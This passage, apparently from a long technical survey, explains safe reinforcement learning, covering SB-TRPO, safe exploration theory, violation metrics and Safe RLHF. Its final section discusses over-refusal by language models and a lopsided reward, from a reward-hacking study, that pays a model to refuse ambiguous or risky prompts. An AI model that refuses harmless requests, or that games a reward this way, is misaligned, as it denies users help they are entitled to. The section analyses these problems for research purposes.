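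$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big),$$

where $\pi$ must lie in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$, and $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost available there. If the current cost is 10 and the best available is 6, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of at most 7.

Some policy always satisfies this condition, so SB-TRPO never has to stop optimizing the reward. Setting $\beta = 1$ requires the full reduction, which recovers CPO with a limit of zero, including its recovery steps. With a smaller $\beta$, many intermediate policies can break the limit. Kanwar and colleagues state that safety during training is outside their scope, and they assume that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

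Requiring a smaller cost reduction at each update can lead to a better final policy. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor, which earns a reward, or stay out. Once inside, it can proceed safely or hit someone. The best policy always enters and always proceeds safely. If the robot initially enters half of the time and sometimes hits someone inside, it will never enter more than half of the time under CPO. The trust region keeps the probability of the unsafe action above zero after any finite number of updates, so entering more often always adds some cost that CPO could avoid. With $\beta$ below 1, the update can make the robot safer inside the corridor without also making it enter less often.

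For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kanwar and colleagues prove that the exact update drives cost to the lowest achievable level. If $\beta$ is below 1, return also converges to the best possible among policies with that cost. Neither result covers how long convergence takes or how many violations occur before then.

### One SB-TRPO step in numbers

With a neural network, SB-TRPO can only approximate this update. It computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for lowering cost, $\Delta_c$, and mixes them:

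$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c.$$

It uses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required cost reduction according to the gradients. In the running example, $\Delta_r = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta_c = (-0.8, -0.6)$. The first raises cost by 0.8 and the second lowers it by 1. With $\beta = 0.75$, the mixture must lower cost by 0.75, so

$$\mu = \frac{0.8 + 0.75}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.86.$$

The resulting step is about $(-0.55, -0.52)$. It lowers return by 0.55, compared with 0.8 for a step that considers only cost.

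The mixture is not the best step that meets the requirement. Its length is only about 0.75, and a full-length step of $(-0.20, -0.98)$ would reduce cost by the same amount while lowering return by only 0.20. Kanwar and colleagues derive a formula for this better step but do not use it because the calculation is numerically fragile for large networks. The table compares the two steps for several values of $\beta$.

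| $\beta$ | Mixing weight $\mu$ | Change in cost | Change in return, mixture | Change in return, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.43 |

A loss of return is consistent with the theorem that Kanwar and colleagues prove for the mixture. The theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. Its guarantee that return does not fall applies only if the angle between the reward gradient and $\Delta_c$ is at most 90 degrees. Here that angle is 143 degrees, so the second guarantee does not apply.

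The condition is stricter than necessary. When the trust region uses Euclidean distance, as here, the mixture changes return by $1 - \cos\theta - \beta$ as a share of the largest possible gain, where $\theta$ is the angle between the reward and cost gradients. With $\beta = 0.75$, return rises whenever $\theta$ is above about 76 degrees, which includes mild conflicts. In stronger conflicts, SB-TRPO gives up return for safety, but it gives up less than CPO's recovery step does.

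Before applying the step, SB-TRPO checks it against the current batch and shortens it until the policy stays within the trust region and the estimated cost does not rise. This check does not enforce the fraction $\beta$, so the actual cost reduction can be smaller than the one predicted from the gradients.

### Tests with a cost limit of zero

In the latest version of their study, Kanwar and colleagues compare SB-TRPO with ten baselines on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. An earlier version had eight tasks and 11 baselines. They trained each algorithm with five seeds for 20 million steps and set every baseline's cost limit to zero.

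They report the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. The safe reward is flawed when returns are negative, because a violation raises the score. The table gives the safe reward followed by the share of violation-free episodes.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
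|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | −1.3, 86% | 1.3, 47% | 0.09, 79% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | −0.73, 82% | 1.2, 45% | 0.23, 75% |
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −1.2, 77% | −0.29, 59% | −0.49, 78% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −1.3, 93% | −0.13, 65% | −0.19, 89% |
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 0.96, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 11, 81% |
| Hopper speed | 860, 100% | 880, 100% | 510, 58% | 72, 60% |
| Swimmer speed | 48, 98% | −3.8, 99% | 18, 57% | 1.3, 33% |

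SB-TRPO earned a positive safe reward on every task while keeping at least 66% of episodes free of violations. On Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, CPO was safer than SB-TRPO but earned a negative reward. PPO-Lagrangian was clearly less safe than SB-TRPO and earned nearly as much reward, though its results varied so much between seeds that the difference in reward means little.

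CPO failed on some tasks, but on Hopper it was as safe as SB-TRPO and earned slightly more reward. Other baselines also offered different trade-offs. On Swimmer, for example, the penalty method P3O earned about twice SB-TRPO's safe reward, and 88% of its episodes were free of violations.

Videos of the trained robots are consistent with their scores. In Car Circle, a car earns reward for driving in a circle within boundaries. CPO's car moved back and forth near the centre, PPO-Lagrangian's circled well but crossed the boundaries, and SB-TRPO's circled and mostly stayed inside them.

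Kanwar and colleagues also found that SB-TRPO's updates on Car Circle were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient, so unlike CPO's updates, they still improved task performance. SB-TRPO's updates also stayed well within 75 degrees of the direction that lowers cost fastest. Reward and safety therefore conflicted less on this task than in the worked example, where the SB-TRPO step is at about 137 degrees to the reward gradient.

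### The violations that remain

No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the goal and push tasks. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18 per episode, although its target was zero. Since 68% of episodes had no cost, the others must have averaged about 56. CPO's average cost was 9.3 across all episodes and about 66 across those with a violation.

Kanwar and colleagues blame sparse feedback and noisy gradients. In these tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss. The problem gets worse as the robot becomes safer. SB-TRPO collects 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. At that length, a policy that has an accident in 1% of episodes will have none in about 82% of its batches. In those batches, the estimated cost gradient is zero, so SB-TRPO takes a step for reward alone, however close the robot passes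 to hazards. On Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, because the update doesn't measure how close a safe policy is to being unsafe.

Longer training helped on Point Button, a task from the earlier version, where both safety and reward were still improving after the usual training time. For real use, Kanwar and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that act while the robot operates.

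### The effect of $\beta$ and of critics

Kanwar and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9. Higher values gave more violation-free episodes but less reward. The results lay along a nearly straight line, and most baselines fell below it. They used 0.75 for every task in the main comparison and concluded that SB-TRPO is not overly sensitive to the choice of $\beta$.

In theory, every value of $\beta$ below 1 leads to the same cost and return in the long run. The experiments still show a trade-off between reward and safety as $\beta$ changes, so either training stopped well before that point or the approximations prevented SB-TRPO from reaching it. In practice, $\beta$ therefore works much like a weight on safety. Kanwar and colleagues object that a positive cost limit confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Their method separates the two in theory,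 but the designer still uses $\beta$ to decide how many violations to accept for more reward.

SB-TRPO's sensitivity to $\beta$ also depends on how it estimates the value of actions. The main version uses the returns the robot received. Another version uses critics, networks trained to predict future reward and cost. With critics, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of episodes without violations from 51% to 69% on Point Goal and from 40% to 62% on Car Goal. At 0.8, the version with critics performed about as well as the main version on three of four tasks. On the fourth, Swimmer, it was just as safe but had a safe reward of 18, compared with 48 for the main version.

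Leaving out the critics makes each update about 30 times faster, but it does not explain SB-TRPO's advantage over CPO. In the earlier version of the study, Kanwar and colleagues tested CPO both with and without critics on three tasks, and its reward was negative on all three.

### Whether a zero limit is a fair test

Most of the baselines were designed for positive cost limits. With a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. An early run of accidents can therefore leave the penalty permanently high, and a multiplier that starts low can leave the robot unsafe for a long time. Kanwar and colleagues changed only the limit in the baselines' default settings, but chose $\beta$ after a search on these tasks.

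The argument for a limit of zero is that the designer wants no violations when a violation means a collision with a person. A positive limit would permit some collisions. The limit that allows learning to progress also varies widely, with estimates of around 17 for the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 for Point Push and well below 1 for the speed and circle tasks.

They also ran four baselines with a limit of 15. The table shows two of these: RCPO, a Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO, which is related to CPO and reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies.

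| Algorithm and limit | Point Goal | Point Push | Car Circle | Swimmer speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6, 68% | 0.33, 79% | 7.5, 99% | 48, 98% |
| RCPO, 0 | −0.01, 85% | −0.48, 84% | 10, 90% | 7.0, 67% |
| RCPO, 15 | 1.0, 71% | 0.43, 60% | 9.4, 61% | 0, 0% |
| C-TRPO, 0 | −2.2, 88% | −1.4, 83% | 0.54, 97% | −18, 97% |
| C-TRPO, 15 | 1.2, 66% | 0.48, 58% | 11, 69% | 0.05, 1% |

On Point Goal, raising the limit from zero to 15 removed most of SB-TRPO's advantage. C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2, and its share of violation-free episodes was almost the same as SB-TRPO's. Much of the constrained methods' failure on this task therefore came from the limit of zero. On the other three tasks, the limit of 15 made both baselines much less safe, and on the Swimmer task it left almost no violation-free episodes. This is unsurprising, because Kanwar and colleagues themselves estimate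 that 15 is far too loose for the speed and circle tasks. A robot can exceed its speed limit a few times in every episode and still meet a limit of 15.

Setting the limit to zero is a fair test for a designer who needs zero violations and wants one setting that works across tasks, and SB-TRPO was the most consistent algorithm under those conditions. Kanwar and colleagues did not test whether constrained methods are inherently worse, which would require tuning each method's limit to the task (for example, 0.5 for the Swimmer and 10 for Point Push) and then counting violation-free episodes.

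## Safety violations during exploration

SB-TRPO trained in a simulator, so Kanwar and colleagues could disregard the accidents it had during training. When a robot learns among people, those accidents are part of the harm. Many studies deliberately leave them out. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say they want a safe final policy and do not try to prevent every violation during training. They associate preventing every violation with methods that start from a known model or a carefully designed safety function.

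### The first encounter

A robot faces five levers that look alike. One gives a reward of 10 per pull, three give a reward of 1, and one injures a bystander. The robot doesn't know which is which. If it tries every lever, it will injure the bystander. If it tries them in random order and stops once it finds the lever that gives 10, it injures the bystander with probability one half, because the dangerous lever is equally likely to come before or after the best one.

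A penalty for injury does not help with the first pull, because until the robot has pulled the dangerous lever, its data are the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. The designer could tell the robot in advance that one of the five levers carries a penalty $C$. A first pull is then worth $(10 + 3 - C)/5$ on average, so a robot that considered only that pull would refuse once $C$ exceeded 13. A robot with many pulls ahead would accept a larger penalty in order to learn, but a large enough penalty would always stop it from pulling any lever, which would prevent injury but also keep it from finding the lever with a reward of 10.

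A constraint on the policy has the same weakness as a safety objective, because a cost limit of zero forbids dangerous actions without identifying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since an untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general version. It concerns any agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying every action, because one that has given low reward a thousand times might give high reward the next time. As a result, every possible event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own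 destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action gives almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

A robot that collides with a person while exploring can injure them permanently. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Resetting the robot after each episode similarly treats mistakes as reversible.

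### Why a new safety critic cannot prevent the first accident

Like any learned filter, a safety critic needs examples of unsafe states. If the recorded trips contain none, a critic that predicts zero danger everywhere fits the data perfectly, and it would allow the dangerous lever along with the others.

One response is to train the critic to overestimate the danger of actions the robot has rarely tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding a training term that raises the critic's danger estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The method then filters actions as SQRL does, and if every candidate exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

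The threshold depends on recent failures:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{failure rate in the previous round}),$$

where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005. In the first round the algorithm sets the previous failure rate equal to $\chi$, which makes the threshold zero. The robot then mostly takes whichever action the critic ranks lowest, and an untrained critic's ranking means nothing.

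The overestimate also lowers the bound on failure probability that the method shares with CPO. If the critic overestimates danger by $\Delta$ on average, the bound for the next policy falls by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With the settings used earlier for CPO, where the permitted excess was 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, an overestimate of 14 times $\epsilon_c$ would cancel the excess. In five simulated robot tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible for a robot that starts with no data and learns only from a signal that it has failed.

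### What prior knowledge changes

If an agent learns from data collected elsewhere, the first encounter with a danger can happen where it does less harm. Besides simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest training with a human present, moving the robot slowly, or using records of past car accidents. But a record of injuries from red levers does not help a robot that faces five grey levers, because it does not show which of the grey ones are dangerous.

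With a correct model, the robot doesn't have to pull the dangerous lever to identify it, because the designer has already worked out which one it is. A known safe policy helps less. If one lever is known to be harmless and to give a reward of 1, the robot can pull it forever without injuring anyone, but it will learn nothing about the other four.

Another possibility is to let the agent consult a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system, as Plaut and colleagues do. Their agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps gets through all of them only 37% of the time. The usual guarantees in learning theory are too weak for this purpose because they require only that the average loss per step shrink to zero.

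Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as good in similar situations. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the rate of questions and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's safety approach zero. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor, and it asks more often when it expects to learn more. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but the mentor's performance may be well below the best possible.

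### What each family promises

The methods described so far differ widely in what they promise about the policies they run before training ends.

| Method | Promise during learning | What the promise needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, SORL, Lagrangian methods | None | Not applicable |
| CPO | Each new policy exceeds the limit by at most a stated amount | Exact updates |
| FCPO | The excess never grows from one policy to the next | Exact updates and a large enough penalty |
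| Conservative safety critic | A bound on each new policy's probability of failure | Enough data and a critic that overestimates danger |
| SOOPER | Every episode meets the limit, with high probability | A cautious safe policy and a model with reliable error estimates |
| Shield | No violations | A correct model of the surroundings |

Unlike CPO's guarantee, that of FCPO, the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, holds from any starting policy. However, it would still allow a robot that begins with 10 contacts per trip above its limit to stay there throughout training. The practical version of FCPO also takes larger, approximate steps, for which the theorem does not hold exactly.

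A filter protects people during learning only if it runs during learning. *MC-CPO* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated tutoring system that can earn almost the maximum engagement reward through a prohibited action. An unconstrained learner violated the constraints in nearly every training episode, and adding a filter for the final evaluation did not change those training violations. A constrained learner committed violations at first but then brought its violation rate close to zero, and its return settled at 0.6 instead of 1.

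### Counting violations

The simplest measure is the total number of violations during training. Dividing it by the increase in return gives the number of violations per point gained. Suppose one robot has 200 violations while its return rises from 10 to 50, and another has 60 while its return rises from 10 to 15. The ratio is 5 for the first robot and 12 for the second. The first robot does better by this measure, which is reasonable if both will keep training until their return reaches 50. If training stops now, however, the second robot will have had less than a third as many violations as the first.

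The final policy's cost does not include safety violations during training. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit while training a simulated humanoid to run, but all of them met it by the end of training.

Ray and colleagues conceded that the cost rate can also hide violations. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot runs ten policies for one trip each, five with a cost of 0 and five with a cost of 50. The average is 25, the same as for a robot with a cost of exactly 25 on every trip. Adding up only the excess, $\max(0, \text{cost} - 25)$, gives 125 for the first robot and 0 for the second. *CRAX* reports this kind of excess as a fraction of the limit.

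Short episodes also make a policy look safer. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot that falls after 20 steps cannot reach a cost of 25, even if every step was unsafe.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) adds a measure of how long violations last, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). To calculate it, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest ratio in each batch of episodes, and average over batches. A 50-step episode with 12 unsafe steps in a row has a ratio of 0.24, which would drop to 0.04 if the same 12 steps came in six separate pairs.

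Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on a task where an agent moves towards a target inside a circular forbidden zone. Trips last up to 50 steps, each step in the zone adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 5. The table shows the results of three algorithms on the hardest level, averaged over three seeds. WCSAC is a version of soft actor-critic that limits the average cost of the worst half of its trips.

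| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in the first, middle and last third of training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.3 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 9.0 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate. WCSAC stayed in the zone much longer at a time, but only WCSAC ended with a safe policy. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. Their procedure strengthens that conclusion because CPO collects ten trips per batch and WCSAC only one, and taking the highest of ten values tends to raise CPO's figure.

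EMCC can mislead when the robot is consistently unsafe for short periods. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because its policy had settled on driving straight through the zone. It did this on almost every trip, but each crossing took only about nine steps, or 0.18 of a trip. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. The measure suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as overheating. It is much less informative about collisions, where one unsafe step may kill someone.

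### A guarantee for every policy

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, aim for zero violation by every policy the learner runs. Their setting has several task objectives, such as speed and energy use, and one or more cost limits. The rewards, the costs and the way actions change the state are unknown, but the learner is given one policy that stays strictly below every limit, along with that policy's expected costs.

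Their algorithm, CSTRL, treats uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about cost in opposite ways. In each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the reward of every action in every state from past trips and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve it. These optimistic estimates draw the learner towards actions it has rarely tried.
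2. It shifts its policy towards the actions with high estimates, then moves the result to the nearest candidate that would meet the limits if costs were as low as the data allow.
3. It works out the highest expected cost the candidate could have, given the data. This is the pessimistic bound, $u$.
4. If $u$ exceeds the limit $d$, it makes a random choice before the trip between the candidate and the known safe policy.

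With a single limit, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

$$\psi = \frac{u-d}{u-s},$$

where $s$ is the safe policy's expected cost. This value brings the expected cost down to exactly $d$ in the worst case. Suppose a trip has ten steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the limit is 0.5 and the safe policy costs 0.1.

| Pessimistic bound on the candidate's cost | Share of trips given to the safe policy |
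|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.5 or less | 0% |

At the start the learner has no data, so the bound is 10 and the learner runs its random candidate on only 4% of trips. As data accumulate, the bound falls and the learner runs the candidate more often.

The "zero violation" guarantee applies to the random choice and the two policies taken together. If the candidate is chosen, the robot follows it for the whole trip, and that trip could have ten contacts. Li and colleagues measure violation by comparing a policy's expected cost with the limit, so they would not count such a trip as a violation. In the lever example, a robot with this guarantee would still pull the dangerous lever sooner or later, but rarely enough to stay within the limit.

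The method also cannot enforce a limit of zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that zero-violation results of this type generally assume a bound on how bad one step can be and a safe policy with a known margin. The formula for $\psi$ shows why both matter. If the worst possible cost of a trip were 1,000 instead of 10, the learner could try its first candidate on only 0.04% of trips. If the safe policy had no margin, so that $s = d$, the learner could never try a candidate that might exceed the limit.

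### How fast the guarantee allows learning

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between CSTRL's final policy and the best safe policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. They measure this gap with a smoothed Tchebycheff score whose ideal values are the best that any safe policy could reach on each objective. Since those values are unknown, the learner estimates them by running one extra trip per objective in every episode, with the same safeguard.

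The final policy's occupancy measure is the average of the earlier policies' occupancy measures, so the final policy is safe if the earlier ones are. The designer also has to store only the final policy.

Safety slows learning through a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\text{largest possible cost}}{\text{limit} - \text{safe policy's cost}}\right)^2,$$

which is $(10/0.4)^2 = 625$ in the example. Halving the margin quadruples the factor, and the learner then needs 16 times as many episodes for the same bound. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, the part of the bound that contains this factor falls below 1 only after about $10^{18}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A real learner could do far better than a worst-case bound, but Li and colleagues report no experiments that would show how much better. The method also needs finitely many states and actions, which excludes most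 of the robots in the benchmarks above.

A second version explores before anyone has chosen how to weigh the objectives, then uses the same data to compute a policy for any weighting. If users later change the weighting, the agent doesn't have to explore again and risk more safety violations in doing so.

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the learner first runs that policy repeatedly to measure the cost. In the example, with a million episodes planned and a 5% allowance for failure, this takes at most about 91,000 trips, all of them safe.

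If nobody knows a safe policy, the learner has to find one, and violations can occur while it searches. Li and colleagues show that the total excess cost is at most the largest possible cost of an episode times the number of episodes in the search. They call this total constant because it does not grow with the number of episodes after the search. It may still be very large. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a margin of 0.4, their bound allows a search on the order of 2.5 billion episodes.

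### Why deleting unsafe policies is not enough

Li and colleagues explain why the shortcut of computing the Pareto front for the task objectives first, then removing the policies that break the limit, can fail. The following figures are invented, and the limit is 0.1 contacts per trip.

| Policy | Speed | Energy saved | Contacts per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Steady | 7 | 6 | 0.05 |
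| Crawl | 3 | 9 | 0.05 |

Rush outperforms Steady on both task objectives, so the unconstrained front contains only Rush and Crawl. Removing Rush because it is unsafe leaves only Crawl. Steady is missing even though it is safe and no other safe policy outperforms it on both objectives. The problem is worse with a single task objective, since the front may contain only one policy, which is unsafe.

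Adding contacts as an objective solves this problem, because Rush has more contacts than Steady and so no longer dominates it. Any policy that dominates a safe one can have no more contacts than the safe one, so it is also safe, and deleting dominated policies loses none of the best safe combinations of speed and energy saving. This supports treating safety as an objective when a designer maps the options. Making safety an objective does not protect anyone during learning, however, because the designer still has to find and run the unsafe policies to draw the full Pareto front.

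### When caution prolongs the danger

Safety restrictions during learning also limit the data a learner can collect. Wendl and colleagues point out that a learner that must be safe under its most pessimistic model can run only some of the truly safe policies, and the best one may be excluded at first. If the learner then chooses only permitted policies that it already expects to have a high return, it may never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

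A slow learner can do more harm in total than a fast one. Suppose a cautious robot has one violation per 100 trips and never improves, while a bolder robot has 20 per 100 for its first 300 trips and then one per 1,000. After 2,000 trips, the cautious robot has had 20 violations and the bold one about 62. After 10,000 trips, the cautious robot has had 100 and the bold one about 70. The bold robot has the lower total after about 6,600 trips, provided that its early violations leave it able to continue. Preferring it also assumes that it is acceptable to make the first people it meets bear the risk.

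*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small scale. It tests a looser version of the constraints in ATACOM, a method that converts a robot's actions into movements that respect known limits. The looser version learned faster and performed better at the end in every task. It had more violations than the stricter version in the first rounds of training, then generally fewer or a similar number, probably because freer movement let the robot learn how to get out of unsafe areas. All versions had almost no violations, so these are small differences between methods that already have a good model.

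*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports a larger effect in planners trained on simulated missions. An unconstrained learner found plans that obeyed the rules, but only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke them. A constrained learner, HardNet-PPO, had to stop exploring a scenario for about 20 missions after each violation. If two thirds of its exploratory missions also broke the rules, it could explore on only about one mission in 14. In two scenarios it deferred even though an acceptable plan existed.

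Results also depended on luck. In one run, HardNet-PPO did reach an acceptable plan under the same limit, with 46 violations in 301 exploratory missions. It then completed 397 of 400 test missions without a violation. In another scenario, it certified a plan as safe, but the plan achieved nothing. The suggested remedies are to direct exploration towards plans whose risk is uncertain or to allow more missions, because a learner that reacts strongly to early violations goes back to standing down.

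Faster learning does not always reduce total safety violations. In *CRAX*, the penalty method P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks and had the best average learning speed. But it also had the largest excess cost during training on seven of the eight. On the humanoid task, its excess cost averaged more than the cost limit itself.

SOOPER shows that a learner can be cautious and still gather useful data. While planning in its learned model, it gives the policy extra reward for reaching situations where its models' predictions differ, and the handover to the cautious policy keeps real episodes within the cost limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total return it loses, compared with always running the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres.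 Across five runs, it roughly doubled the return of the cautious policy it started from and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This depended on a cautious policy that already worked and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates.

### When violations do no harm

A designer who trains entirely in simulation can choose the method that finds the best safe final policy and ignore violations during training. The unconstrained mission planner was the better learner by that standard, since its failures wasted only computing time.

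This reasoning stops applying when learning continues outside the simulator. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies on five tasks with altered dynamics, then let several algorithms continue from them on the true dynamics, as a robot would after leaving a simulator. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. The baselines, which included CRPO and a Lagrangian method, started from the same policies but sometimes exceeded it. Plaut and colleagues expect sufficiently general agents to meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, however thorough their training, and there the agent must again choose between actions it has never tried.

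## The same choice in training language models to be helpful and harmless

Developers who tune a language model with reinforcement learning also have to choose between setting a limit on harm and combining helpfulness and harmlessness in a joint objective. The language model is the policy, and one response to one prompt usually counts as an episode. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

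In language model training, helpfulness takes the place of return and harm that of cost. Being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm when a user asks for something dangerous. A model can avoid all harm by refusing every request, just as the warehouse robot can avoid all collisions by standing still. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the main way safety training makes a language model less helpful.

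### Adding, multiplying or limiting

Suppose a request could serve a legitimate or a criminal purpose. The model can refuse, give general information, or give full instructions. The table shows invented scores for helpfulness and harm, each between 0 and 1, and three ways to combine them.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harm | Sum, weight 0.4 | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 5 | Product | Harm limit of 0.2 per response |
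|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Allowed |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | Allowed, most helpful |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −3.50 | 0.10 | Forbidden |

The sum subtracts the weighted harm from helpfulness. The full instructions score highest at weights below 0.625, the partial answer between 0.625 and 4, and refusal above 4. The product multiplies helpfulness by one minus harm. The partial answer scores highest on the product, which needs no weight, but greater helpfulness can still make up for greater harm. If the full instructions had a harm score of 0.5, their product would be 0.5 and they would beat the partial answer. A harm limit of 0.2 on each response would still rule them out.

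A limit of 0.2 on average harm is much looser, because the model can give full instructions one time in eight and the partial answer otherwise. Average harm is then exactly 0.2, and average helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

Badly chosen rewards can train a model to over-refuse. One deliberately lopsided reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3 points for refusing a risky prompt and −3 for answering it. On a benign prompt, refusing earns −1.5 and answering earns 1.5. A model that can't tell whether a prompt is risky scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third. On prompts labelled ambiguous, refusing earns 2 and answering earns 0.5, so refusing always scores higher. A second version of the reward removes that incentive by lowering the score for refusing ambiguous prompts to −0.2.

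*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds scores for safety and helpfulness and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. Giving safety and over-refusal similar weights did not work here either, because the model in early experiments swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. The final version weights safety much more heavily.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF. The first step was to separate judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one preference has to decide privately how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label whether each response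 was safe across 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$, which learns to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since they could not guarantee this for every possible response, they limited the average instead:

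$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the model's response. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

They applied the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions. In each round they collected new responses and labels, retrained both scoring models and tuned the language model again. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still made the model produce harmful responses. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

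These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data, so they do not show what the limit contributed. Dai and colleagues provide a more direct comparison by training on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The search was coarse, with only two workable weights, and a value between 2 and 5 might have done better. The cost model mattered too, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

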